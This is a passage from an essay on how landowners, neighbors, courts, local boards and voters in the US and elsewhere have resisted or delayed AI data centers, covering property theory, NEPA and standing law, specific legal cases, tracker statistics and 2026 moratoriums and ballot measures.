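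The owners have lost in court, but the line is well behind schedule. PSEG had wanted a decision by the end of March 2026 so that the line could enter service in June 2027. The Maryland Public Service Commission's *Order on Revised Procedural Schedule* (2026) sets the main hearings for May 2027 and a target of about July 20 for the final order, nearly 16 months later than PSEG wanted. PSEG expects construction to take another 15 to 18 months, which would push completion to late 2028 or early 2029.

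The refusals probably explain some of the delay, since the state program asked for more time in April 2026 because its data were incomplete. They don't explain all of it, because the program estimated that it needs about 30 months to assess an application, so PSEG's timetable was doubtful from the start. PJM has warned that Maryland could face "system collapse and blackouts" as early as June 2027, according to WCBM's *PSEG plans to push back Maryland Piedmont power line completion until 2028*. If PJM is right, the delay would affect the landowners' neighbors as well as data centers.

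Georgia Power is planning a large expansion of its grid, partly for data centers, and nearly 30 homes stand in the way of one proposed line, Hong (2026) reports in *'My childhood home is being taken'*. A defender of the project told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, in *The data center boom is transforming Georgia* (2026), that most cases end in agreement, often at prices well above market value. Even if so, the owners bargain knowing that the utility can take their property if they refuse. The Macon Melody's *Georgia Power has a massive plan for new power lines* describes neighbors who sold their houses before the utility could take them. Those sales show that the owners preferred Georgia Power's price to one set by a court, which is much less than consent.

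### Property as protection and property as power

The hope that landowners might restrain the powerful long predates data centers. In *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), the English political writer James Harrington argued that political power follows land ownership, so a country whose land is spread among many people will not stay under one man's rule. The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek made a broader version of the argument in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). He thought that nobody has complete power over us because many people acting independently control the means of production, so a person turned away by one employer, landlord or printer can go to another.

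On this view, owning 71 acres protects Huddleston's freedom to speak as well as her log home. She doesn't depend on the county for her house or her living, so she can use the national press to denounce a project the county favors. And because thousands of people are in her position, no company can win them all over by persuading a single official.

Morris Cohen, an American philosopher, thought that this described only half of what property does. Lawyers had long distinguished *dominium*, the ownership of things, from *imperium*, the power to rule people. In "Property and Sovereignty" (1927), Cohen argued that *dominium* brings *imperium* with it. Owners can keep others from using what they own, and if others need it to live, the owners can make them work, pay or obey in return. The owner of a factory in a town with no other employer governs the workers much as a minor prince would. Cohen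 thought that owners' power, like any other form of government, needed justification and limits, but he didn't conclude that society should abolish private property.

The Kentucky project supplies evidence for both men. MacDonald (2026), in *'I'm being ran out of Mason County'*, reports that the data center plans included Meadowland Village, a trailer park whose residents don't own the ground under their homes, and that residents received offers of $50,000 to leave. Dozens of them will probably have to move, and one expected to have 90 days to do it. Lisa Helphinstine told MacDonald that she had no idea where she would go, because local land came only in lots of five acres or more. Huddleston could stay because the law let her decide what happened to her land, but the park's landlord had the same right, so the residents could be made to leave.

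Another difficulty for Hayek's argument is that it depends on dispersed ownership, but landowners have the right to sell, and every farm that a large technology company buys makes ownership a little more concentrated. The buyer then has the same right to exclude others from 2,000 acres and the computers on them. A few companies already own most of the world's compute. Their control over who may rent it and at what price is the kind of power that worried Cohen, and a property rule protects it.

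### When the farmer wants to sell

Huddleston was on the same side as her neighbors who opposed the project, but landowners and their neighbors often disagree. Tom's Hardware's *Ex-farm bureau chief invites AI data center developers to buy his land* describes a farmer who wants a data center despite strong local opposition and argues that a blocked $6.3 billion project will move to willing neighbors.

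Suppose a farmer owns 100 acres that are worth $600,000 as farmland at the Mason County rate. A company offers $4.8 million, which we assume for simplicity is the most the land is worth to it. The sale would then create a gain of $4.2 million. Sixty nearby households expect noise, traffic and a worse view. If each would lose the equivalent of $50,000, the total harm is $3 million, and the farmer could compensate everyone and still profit. If each would lose $100,000, the harm is $6 million, which is more than the gain from the sale.

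If the farmer may sell freely, the sale will probably happen in both cases. The neighbors could pay the farmer to refuse, but they would have to raise $70,000 per household, and each would be tempted to let the others pay. Calabresi and Melamed describe the same problem using the example of a landowner who sells to a polluter. If every household had a veto instead, the neighbors would usually block the harmless project as well as the harmful one, because even if each household is 95 percent likely to accept fair compensation, the chance that all 60 do is about 5 percent.

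A liability rule works better in theory. A public body estimates the harm and charges the company for it, and the company builds only if the site is worth that much to it. But officials would have to put a price on quiet evenings, and someone as attached to her home as Huddleston would find any figure they chose insulting. Calabresi and Melamed's remaining option, a rule of inalienability, forbids the transaction altogether. They favor it where the harm so clearly exceeds the benefit that calculating a price would be wasted effort. That may be true of a smelter beside a village, but it is less obvious for a data center, whose effects depend heavily on its design.

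In practice, most places leave the choice to an elected board with power over zoning, which can stop the farmer without buying the land. Property owners can challenge such restrictions, and in Hill County, Texas, property rights weakened a local check on data centers. After the county imposed a moratorium on data centers, opponents sued for $100 million, claiming in part that it was a taking of property, according to *Machines Fight Back* (2026) by the law firm K&L Gates. The county soon repealed the moratorium and adopted a new approval procedure, according to the firm's *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026).

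Hayek's argument favors the farmer, because if dispersed property protects people from the powerful, it must also protect a farmer from a county majority, including one that dislikes AI. But such a system does little to restrain a company that needs only willing sellers. Cohen's argument gives the neighbors a claim to be heard, since one person's sale will change how 60 households live. It also gives the farmer a claim, since a neighbor's veto is power over a family's retirement, and the neighbors may own comfortable houses and have nothing to lose by saying no. Cohen's reasoning therefore supports limits on both the farmer and the neighbors, set by someone accountable to both.

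None of these people represents the wider public that concentrated AI power might harm. The farmer weighs a price against a way of life, and the neighbors weigh noise, water and the value of their homes. If the computers on those 100 acres help a few firms to dominate an economy, the harm will fall mostly on people who live nowhere near them, and no appraiser could estimate it. Calabresi and Melamed thought that real harm with no acceptable measure can sometimes justify forbidding a sale. But harm spread over a whole country is a reason for the country to decide, and gives neither the farmer nor the 60 households any special right to decide for everyone else.

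## Rights to be consulted and to sue

Most people who will live beside a data center own none of the land it needs, so they can't stop it by refusing to sell. They have weaker legal rights instead. Officials may have to tell them about the project and let them speak, and if officials skip a required step, the neighbors may be able to sue.

### From notice to refusal

"Consultation" can mean several rights that differ greatly in strength. A right to be informed obliges officials to publish their plans, perhaps in a newspaper advertisement. A right to be heard obliges them to let people speak before the decision, even if the officials have already made up their minds. A right to a reasoned answer also obliges them to respond to serious objections, and a court can check whether they did. Only a right to refuse lets its holder block the plan.

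Residents who face a rezoning usually get notice and a hearing, but the elected board seldom has to explain its vote. Federal agencies, by contrast, must respond to substantive comments on a major environmental study, and a court can overturn a decision that ignores an important part of the problem, though an agency may still reject every comment it receives. In "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation in federal housing programs, called informing and consultation forms of tokenism because people who can only speak cannot make sure that anyone heeds them.

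Even a weak right can halt construction if officials violate it. In June 2025, the supervisors of Botetourt County, Virginia, voted 5–0 for an agreement with Google's developer that they had added to the agenda during the meeting, according to a lawsuit by Robert Dallas, who lives less than half a mile from the site. Dallas sued on November 2, 2026. Three weeks later, a judge rescinded the county's approvals and stopped the work, according to All Virginia News' *Judge halts Google data center construction in Botetourt County* (2026). The supervisors must now hold a proper public hearing before they act again, but they may still approve the same agreement afterward.

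Residents have less protection against data centers on federal land, because state permit rules and local zoning generally don't bind the federal government. The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes that Congress change this for data centers that draw on public aquifers or regional power lines. Communities could then reject a project that didn't meet standards they had set. This would give them a limited right of refusal, which a later Congress could take away.

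### A duty to study, not to refrain

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the best-known US law on consultation, gives the people consulted no right to refuse a project. A federal agency may approve a harmful version of a project even after publishing a study that includes less damaging alternatives. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court wrote that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." The law firm Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Instructs Courts to Provide Substantial Deference to Agencies* contrasts NEPA with the Clean Air Act, which imposes substantive environmental obligations.

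Opponents therefore get most of their power under NEPA from lawsuits and the delay they cause. While an agency redoes a study that a judge has found defective, the builder keeps paying for land, staff and loans. To avoid this, agencies write very long studies that they hope will survive a lawsuit, and writing them also takes time.

Judge Karen Henderson of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., thinks environmental groups rarely win in court but often stop projects anyway, because developers give up or never apply. For these groups, she complains, "delay is the coin of the realm." Her opinion came in a case about an extension of the Mountain Valley gas pipeline. Opponents of the pipeline had challenged permit after permit until Congress approved them all and barred further suits. The law professor Nicholas Bagley, who wants courts to supervise agencies less, quotes the opinion at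 length in the Social Science Research Council's *A Conservative Law of Abundance?* and calls it a good one.

The Environmental Law Institute's *An "Abundance" of Questions* (2026) disputes how common this is. Full environmental impact statements, the most demanding kind of NEPA study, make up about 1 percent of NEPA documents, and opponents sued over only 1.5 percent of the wind and solar projects built or proposed between 2010 and 2021. The median time for an impact statement fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024. These figures weaken Henderson's picture of a country paralyzed by litigation, but they leave out developers who never applied, and a gigawatt campus with its own gas plant may well attract more lawsuits than a solar farm.

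Even at 2.2 years, a full impact statement could take longer than building the largest data centers. But few data centers on private land need one, so NEPA greatly slows only a small number of projects.

### Who may bring a case

Only a plaintiff with standing can sue in federal court over a missed step. In two decisions, the Supreme Court explained most of what standing requires in environmental cases.

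In the 1960s, Walt Disney's company planned a $35 million ski resort in Mineral King, a valley in California's Sequoia National Forest. The Sierra Club sued the government for approving it, citing the club's long-standing interest in conservation and deliberately not claiming that its own members used the valley. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the Supreme Court accepted that damage to scenery and wildlife can count as an injury, even if nobody loses money. But it held that the plaintiff must be among the people injured, reasoning that if a strong interest in the subject were enough, any organization or citizen with the same interest could sue.

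The club lost, but it easily fixed the problem by amending its complaint to say that its members hiked and camped in Mineral King, and the case continued. Disney eventually gave up, and in 1978 Congress added the valley to Sequoia National Park.

*Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) made the test stricter. The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult wildlife officials before they fund projects that might harm a listed species, and the government had decided that this requirement didn't apply abroad. Two members of Defenders of Wildlife objected. One had traveled to Egypt to see the habitat of the Nile crocodile, and the other to Sri Lanka, home of endangered elephants and leopards. Both hoped to go back, but neither had a date or a ticket. The Court held that wanting to return "some day" wasn't enough to give them standing to sue.

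Justice Scalia's opinion set out three requirements that federal courts still use. The plaintiff must have a concrete injury that is actual or imminent, the defendant's conduct must have caused it, and a ruling for the plaintiff must be likely to remedy it. The Court also held that Congress can't get around these requirements by giving every citizen a right to see the law obeyed. It said that people with a grievance shared equally by everyone else should take it to the elected branches.

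The requirements for suing are a little looser for people who have been denied a procedural right. Scalia gave the example of a proposed dam. If the agency failed to prepare an impact statement, someone who lives beside the site can sue without proving that the statement would have changed the decision, but someone at the other end of the country can't sue.

### Could anyone sue over concentrated AI power?

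Suppose a woman in Oregon sues over a federal permit for a new data center campus in Indiana because she believes it will help a few firms dominate the economy and eventually the government. Even if she is right, she would have trouble establishing standing to sue. The injury she fears hasn't happened yet, and she shares it with 340 million other people. Causation would also be hard to show, because the harm would depend on what the company does with its computers, on many other data centers and perhaps on a future president. Winning wouldn't help her much either, because the company could build in Ohio or rent computers that already exist.

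She would also need a law that the permit violates. NEPA is unlikely to be that law because it deals with the physical environment. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, residents argued that restarting the undamaged reactor would harm their mental health, and that regulators had to study this harm. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). It accepted that fear of an accident can damage health, but held that this harm was too remote from a change in the physical environment for NEPA to cover, and harm from fear of oligarchy is even more remote.

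Antitrust law addresses concentrated market power. A rival or customer might sue a company that used its control of compute to shut out competitors. But size alone isn't illegal, and constructing a large building doesn't ordinarily violate antitrust law.

State courts can set their own rules of standing, which are sometimes more generous. After a Virginia appeals ruling in 2026, the law firm Williams Mullen warned developers in *Digital Gateway in Jeopardy* (2026) that opponents of large land-use decisions in the state will often be able to show standing. But those opponents are normally neighbors, and they must still identify a rule that officials broke.

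Plaintiffs who want to stop a data center sue over noise, air, water or defective public notice. Air pollution is a particularly useful ground because the Clean Air Act lets private people sue polluters directly. Nearly every major federal environmental law has a similar provision, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. The NAACP (2026) sued Elon Musk's company xAI over its gas turbines, alleging illegal air pollution that harms NAACP members. The size of xAI's models doesn't affect whether that claim succeeds.

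### How *Seven County* narrowed review

In 2025, the Supreme Court made NEPA lawsuits much harder to win. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a proposed 88-mile railway in northeastern Utah that would carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin to the national rail network. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Restores Agency Deference In NEPA Reviews* (2025), the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railways, had produced an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court still blocked the approval, ruling that the board hadn't properly analyzed the extra oil drilling at one end of the line and the refining at the other.

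All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, told courts to give agencies substantial deference on what to study and in how much detail. The board also didn't have to consider the effects of projects separate from the railway in time and place, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). The other three justices agreed with the result on narrower grounds.

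The law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* explains that, under the opinion, a court that finds a study defective can leave the approval in place while the agency repairs the study. This may matter just as much to anyone who relies on delay. As an invented example, suppose a typical lawsuit used to have a 30 percent chance of success, and a successful one delayed the builder by two years. The expected delay was then 7.2 months. If deference reduces the chance to 10 percent, and judges suspend only half of the approvals they find defective, the expected delay falls to 1.2 months. Both changes shorten the expected delay, and their effects multiply. Lawsuits may still deter lenders, whatever the chance of success.

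*Seven County* also makes it easier to approve the infrastructure around a data center without examining the data center. An agency that licenses a gas pipeline now has a good argument for leaving the data center that will burn the gas out of its environmental review, at least if someone else is building the data center on a different schedule. A Cato Institute article, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, welcomes the decision for ending an era in which lower courts used a procedural law to block infrastructure. But it also points out that the Supreme Court had never ruled for a NEPA challenger, so the law was always weaker there than in the lower courts where delays began.

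### A newspaper notice in Virginia

Data center opponents won their biggest victory, the defeat of the Prince William Digital Gateway, without NEPA. The project would have put 37 data centers on about 2,100 acres next to Manassas National Battlefield Park. It began in late 2020 with landowners who wanted to sell, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026). The county's supervisors approved the rezonings in December 2023 after a public hearing of roughly 27 hours.

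Neighbors disliked the project for many reasons, but their legal case centered on the county's public notice, according to Wittenberg (2026) in *Virginia appeals court halts data center near Civil War battlefield*. Twelve residents of the Oak Valley neighborhood argued that the county had run its advertisements in the Washington Post on the wrong schedule and hadn't made the application materials available when the first one appeared, WTOP's *Judge voids Digital Gateway rezoning in Prince William County* reported. A trial judge voided the rezonings in August 2025, and a unanimous appeals court agreed on March 31, 2026.

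The rezonings were void from the start, even though better advertisements seem unlikely to have changed many minds after 27 hours of testimony. Judge Stuart Raphael reasoned that the legislature had chosen strict rules, and that failing to enforce them as written would "undo that legislative choice" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026).

This right helped stop the project, but the county could still have advertised correctly and voted again. According to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026), the county instead dropped its appeal in April. One of the two developers had already withdrawn, and the other, QTS, ended the project on July 2, almost five years after the county began planning for it. Another developer could still apply, because the court left in place the 2022 plan that marks the area for data centers.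 When QTS withdrew, it emphasized its other long-term investments in Virginia.

### Gas turbines in Memphis, groundwater in Santiago

xAI began installing gas turbines at its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis in June 2024 without air permits, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The center's lawyers, who represent the NAACP, photographed 35 turbines from the air and threatened to sue. xAI removed the unpermitted ones, and in July 2025 the county permitted 15. Within weeks, an affiliate had bought a former power plant site across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI ran at least 27 more turbines without permits for Colossus 2, the NAACP alleged when it sued in April 2026. The company replied that state regulators had told it that temporary turbines on trailers were exempt. On October 30, a federal judge ruled that they were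 not exempt as "mobile sources" and let the case proceed, as Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reported, but she has not yet decided on penalties or an order to stop. Mississippi's permit board, meanwhile, upheld a permit for 41 permanent turbines in November, according to Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*. So far, the right to clean air has changed which turbines xAI may use and where, without stopping either data center.

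In the Chilean case, Google obtained an environmental permit in 2020 for a $200 million data center in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago. The original design could draw 169 liters of groundwater a second in a region that had suffered a decade of drought. Local activists campaigned against it, and opponents challenged the permit in the Second Environmental Court, one of Chile's three specialist tribunals for such disputes. In February 2024, the court partially annulled the permit and ruled that the authorities had to reconsider the effect on Santiago's aquifer, taking climate change into account.

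Google said that September that it would start the application again for the same site, using air cooling instead of the earlier system, which needed more water. The ruling therefore delayed and changed the project. If Google builds the new version, it will meet the main objection about water but probably use more electricity, and it will own the same computers as under the original plan.

Chilean law gave the opponents somewhat stronger grounds for a challenge than NEPA would have. In Chile, the environmental review ends in a permit that the authorities can refuse, so a defect in the review is also a defect in the permit. Still, the court could only send the authorities back to examine the aquifer, and it had no reason to consider whether a large foreign technology company should control more of the world's computing.

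### Tribal consultation and consent

US law treats Native American tribes as governments, and federal agencies owe them a separate kind of consultation. Under the National Historic Preservation Act, an agency that approves or funds a project must consult any tribe that attaches religious or cultural significance to a historic place the project may affect, even if the place is outside the tribe's reservation. Executive Order 13175, which President Clinton signed in 2000, requires consultation on federal policies that affect tribes, but tribes can't enforce the order in court.

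Tribes can sue to enforce the National Historic Preservation Act. In 2010, the Quechan Tribe persuaded a federal judge in California to halt a large solar project on federal land because the government had not consulted the tribe adequately, though it had sent letters and held general meetings. The tribe did not have to show that the project was a bad idea. But if an agency consults properly, considers the objections and rejects them, it can usually go ahead.

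Public pressure can sometimes produce a better result than the law requires. The builders of Ten West Link, a power line between Arizona and California, moved their route after an outcry over a wildlife refuge and sacred Indigenous land, according to the Environmental Law Institute. The project went ahead on a new route that followed existing infrastructure, which also kept down construction costs and time.

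Free, prior and informed consent is a stronger standard than consultation, because the community must agree to the project, without coercion, before the decision is made, and with a proper understanding of the consequences. Under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), governments shall consult Indigenous peoples in good faith in order to obtain this consent before approving projects that affect their lands. Lawyers disagree about whether this forbids projects without consent. The United States endorsed the declaration in 2010 but said it wasn't legally binding, and that it understood the consent provisions to require meaningful consultation but not necessarily agreement.

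On its own trust land, a tribe has something much closer to a property owner's veto. A company that wants to lease the land or run a power line across it generally needs the tribe's consent, although Congress can change that rule. The veto is unusual because the tribe holds it as a government, so its members can decide together what they want, and because the tribe doesn't have to prove damage to air or water. It could refuse a data center simply because it distrusts the owner, or demand a share of the computers in exchange for its consent, while a zoning board that did either would probably end up in court.

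### Is it dishonest to argue about water?

Some opponents of data centers mainly want to restrain the companies that own them. If they sue over wells or newspaper advertisements, critics can fairly ask whether those are their real concerns. Judge Henderson thinks environmental groups use environmental law to obstruct development in general, and she wants judges to look harder at groups whose members have little connection to a project. Pretexts also weaken public debate, because a town may spend a year arguing about water use when many residents are worried about something else.

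The reply is that the law allows people to sue only on certain grounds, and using one of them isn't a lie. The Sierra Club cared about Mineral King before the Supreme Court told it to claim harm to members who hiked there, and its members did hike there. A court needs to know whether the injury is real and whether somebody broke the law, but usually not whether the injury is the plaintiff's main concern. Someone living half a mile from xAI's turbines might also sincerely worry about both the pollution and the concentration of AI power.

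That defense covers only true claims. An opponent who predicts that a project will dry up wells, when its design uses hardly any water, is misleading people, whatever the motive.

There is also a decent reason to keep the grounds for suing narrow. A judge can find out whether a county published its notice on time, but how much computing power one company should have is a national political question, the kind *Lujan* leaves to elected officials. People who fear unaccountable power should be wary of giving that decision to judges, who are unelected.

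A more serious problem for the case for scattered vetoes is that the remedy depends on the harm opponents plead. A company can switch to air cooling, install cleaner turbines or wait for the county to give proper notice, and then build. If the site has plenty of water and clean power and the county follows the notice rules, opponents may have no grounds to sue, even if the data center gives the company more computing power than any of its rivals, while a small hospital with a defective rezoning notice would face much greater legal risk.

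The parties to a lawsuit can settle on terms that no judge could order. In theory, a group suing over an aquifer could drop its case in return for independent audits of the company's AI models. But if the company could end the lawsuit by installing $20 million of cooling equipment, it would have little reason to give up anything worth more than that.

These limits apply mainly in court. An elected board deciding whether to rezone a field has far more discretion than a judge, and voters don't have to show standing. Opponents who think AI companies have too much power can say so in a council chamber or on a ballot petition, so they have less justification for limiting their arguments to water.

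## Local approval, moratoriums and ballot votes

Elected boards and voters have more freedom than judges to refuse a data center, and they used it far more often in 2026 than in earlier years. It is harder to establish how much building they stopped, because the best-known totals combine canceled projects with delayed ones.

### Ways to refuse

The most direct way for a local government to refuse a data center is to vote against rezoning the land. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports, using figures from the tracking firm Relae, that community pushback ended 16 US projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and blocked four more with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five.

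Some developers withdraw before anyone votes. A company dropped its plan for a $400 million data center in Fauquier County, Virginia, in July 2024, before a planning commission hearing, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. The company may have been too pessimistic, since planning commissions usually only give advice. In Fort Worth, Texas, the city council approved a $750 million campus that September, even though the zoning commission had narrowly voted against it in July.

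Officials can also withhold approval until a developer proposes a different building. In Henrico County, Virginia, the developer DC Blox withdrew plans for a data center of up to 195,000 square feet after county staff and residents raised concerns about noise and appearance. It then proposed a single-story building a third the size, on a part of the property that needed no rezoning.

A size cap bans only data centers above a certain power demand. Many local measures in 2026 set the cap at 25 megawatts, which *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) describes as aimed at hyperscale sites. The Anthropic–Amazon campus in Indiana has a power demand about 40 times that limit. Of all the local rules, a cap comes closest to targeting concentrated AI power, because it blocks an AI campus but still lets a hospital or bank build a server room.

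Moratoriums usually give officials time to write rules. In May 2026, the town board of Lysander, New York, unanimously adopted a six-month moratorium at a meeting where more than 350 residents turned out to oppose a 300 MW project, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research center in Albany. Some places go further. Peculiar, Missouri, removed data centers from its zoning code in 2024, which ended a $1.5 billion proposal.

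In many places, residents who can't persuade their council can petition for an initiative, which puts a new law on the ballot, or a referendum, which lets voters overturn a council decision. The number of signatures required varies by place. In Wilmington, Ohio, opponents of a $6 billion data center needed 1,122 valid signatures to force a vote on rezoning its land.

Petitions often fail on technicalities. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* reports that the town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected a petition with about 2,800 signatures because it lacked legal descriptions of the properties. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that the city's tax incentives for a data center were not open to a referendum. The council in Mason, Michigan, repealed the ordinance that residents had petitioned against, but the mayor pointed out that the council could pass it again at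 its next meeting. Even a successful vote isn't always final, because developers can sue and a state legislature can override local rules.

### Voting out the officials

The council of Warrenton, Virginia, approved an Amazon data center in February 2023. In November 2024, residents voted out every council member who had supported it, according to Data Center Watch, leaving only opponents on the council. The election came 21 months after the approval, a delay in which a developer could make substantial progress.

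A new board may also be unable to easily undo the old board's agreements. Officials in King George County, Virginia, approved a $6 billion Amazon project in December 2023, along with a performance agreement and a tax abatement. The newly elected supervisors voted early the next year to renegotiate, and considered turning more than 500 acres of Amazon's land back into farmland. A year later, the two sides were still disputing whether the county had to honor the agreement.

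Recall elections are faster, where state law allows them. Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials in June 2023 for supporting a $100 million data center, and the new board canceled the project the following month.

Some states also elect their utility commissioners. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Georgia's Public Service Commission in November 2026 for the first time since 1996. Data centers' effect on electricity bills had already been a major issue in the 2025 special elections, when the party gained its first two seats. Electing commissioners gives people who live nowhere near a data center some influence over the terms on which it operates, although Georgians were voting on many other issues too.

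### What the trackers count

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. Its researchers search local news, government filings, petitions and social media. They call a project "blocked" if local authorities deny it a permit or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition. A project is "delayed" if opposition has disrupted its schedule but the developer is still seeking approval.

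The first Data Center Watch report, which covered roughly two years up to March 2025, counted $18 billion of projects as blocked and $46 billion as delayed. One project, planned by the developer Tract in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, accounted for $14 billion of the blocked total. Tract withdrew the plan in May 2024 and announced a similar one in the Buckeye area three months later, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats the replacement as a separate project, so it still counts the original as blocked. Without the original, the blocked total would be about $4 billion.

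The delayed category is just as mixed. More than half of its value was the Prince William Digital Gateway, which has since collapsed, but it also included a $3 billion project in Powhatan County, Virginia, that local officials had already approved by three votes to two. A combined total for blocked and delayed projects can therefore include both projects that will never be built and projects that may open a few months late.

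The later headline totals do add them together. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives at least $156 billion for 2025, counting only projects with publicly disclosed values. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports nearly as much for the first quarter of 2026 alone. The second quarter was quieter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), but the affected projects still made up more than half of the large developments Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. Relae and the news site Heatmap count only cancellations. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports more than $260 billion for the first nine months of the year, about half of it in the third quarter.

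| Period | Tracker | Counts | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | About 48 | At least $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |
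| July–September 2026 | Heatmap | Canceled | — | About $130 billion |

Heatmap's figure for the third quarter is twice Relae's, even though both cover cancellations after local opposition. Heatmap thinks its total is probably too low, because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. Because the two figures differ so much, all the dollar figures here are probably best treated as rough estimates.

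The cause of a delay is also hard to determine. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) covers a forecast by the data firm Sightline Climate that as many as half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could be late, with shortages of power and grid equipment among the reasons. Data Center Watch itself warns that blaming delays on opposition alone oversimplifies. A developer who can't get a grid connection or a tenant may well withdraw after a bad public hearing, and a tracker might then attribute the withdrawal to local opposition.

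### Announced value and lost capacity

Even a correct total of canceled investment would not measure how much computing capacity the country lost. Suppose a company wants one $5 billion campus and applies in three counties to be safe. If two refuse and the third agrees, a tracker would record $10 billion of canceled projects, even though the company can still build the campus it wanted.

Developers announce far more than they build. The US pipeline of disclosed data center projects reached 241 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie (2026), but only a third of that was under active development. A project's cost also doesn't reliably indicate how much power it will use. The Powhatan project was to draw 300 MW and cost $3 billion, while a developer in Tonawanda, New York, expects to build a 300 MW project for $2 billion.

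The trackers can also undercount, because they can't include projects that developers never proposed. Some local and state governments now restrict data centers before any company applies, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). If a developer avoids a county because of these rules, the trackers have no canceled project to record.

The boom has continued anyway. Industrial Info Resources (2026) counted 2,441 US data centers, worth $2.48 trillion, that developers plan to start building between 2026 and 2028. Heatmap's figure of $260 billion in cancellations is about a tenth of that value. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports record construction in the first half of 2026 and a vacancy rate of 1.4 percent in the main US markets. With so little vacant space, a company that loses a site can't easily rent instead, so each refusal does more harm to the company.

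Heatmap found that about half of the data center projects that met local backlash in 2026 were cancelled. Most projects face no local opposition, however. In late 2025, local people were contesting at least 99 of 770 planned projects, according to Heatmap data cited by Gizmodo. If half of those failed, opposition would have removed about 6 percent of the planned projects. So a determined community has a good chance of keeping a data center out, but there have been too few such communities to stop the industry from growing.

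### Statewide pauses

A developer refused by one town can try another, but a statewide moratorium would leave it only other states to try. By June 2026, legislators in 14 states had considered such a moratorium, according to the Rockefeller Institute. A Virginia bill would have applied to data centers as small as 1 MW, while bills in Minnesota, Oklahoma, Vermont and Wisconsin started at 100 MW.

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium, which would have paused data centers of more than 20 MW until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24, 2026, saying she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed it if it had exempted a development already under way at a former paper mill in Jay. The state's incoming governor, Hannah Pingree, has also called for a pause.

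New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on June 4, also starting at 20 MW. In July, Governor Kathy Hochul launched a one-year halt with a 50 MW threshold. Her office called it the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers.

The halt may have little effect on the AI industry. The Rockefeller Institute describes five recent proposals in the state, in Lysander, Tonawanda, Massena, Ilion and Albany. All are above 50 MW, but together they would draw only about 1,600 MW, less than Microsoft's Fairwater site should use in 2028. The grid operator's backlog had already put the Tonawanda application on hold. A pause in Texas or Georgia, where developers are building much more, would affect the largest companies more. The governor of Texas ordered one in August, and Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has called for one.

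### The votes of November 3, 2026

Local ballots in 10 states included 41 measures on data centers on election day. Voters chose to limit data centers in 40 of the 41, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for certain developments, including data centers. Election-night reports gave different totals, partly because officials were still counting. Some reports mention 13 states, but that figure includes votes earlier in the year and three due in December.

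Nine of the 40 results were non-binding. Seven of those came from questions that invited voters to express support for data centers, and voters declined. The other 31 results had legal force:

| What voters did | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Banned all data centers | 5 | California, Florida, Ohio |
| Banned most or only large data centers | 12 | Kansas, Maine, Ohio |
| Imposed six-month moratoriums | 3 | Maine |
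| Required voter approval for certain large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Introduced zoning where there had been none | 2 | Ohio |
| Required financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Ohio |
| Rejected rezonings or other steps toward a project | 6 | Nevada, Ohio |

*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77 percent of voters across all the measures rejected data center development. Ruddock lists five Ohio communities where restrictions passed with more than 70 percent of the vote. An affiliate of Leading the Future, the super PAC funded partly by AI investors, had spent heavily in Ohio.

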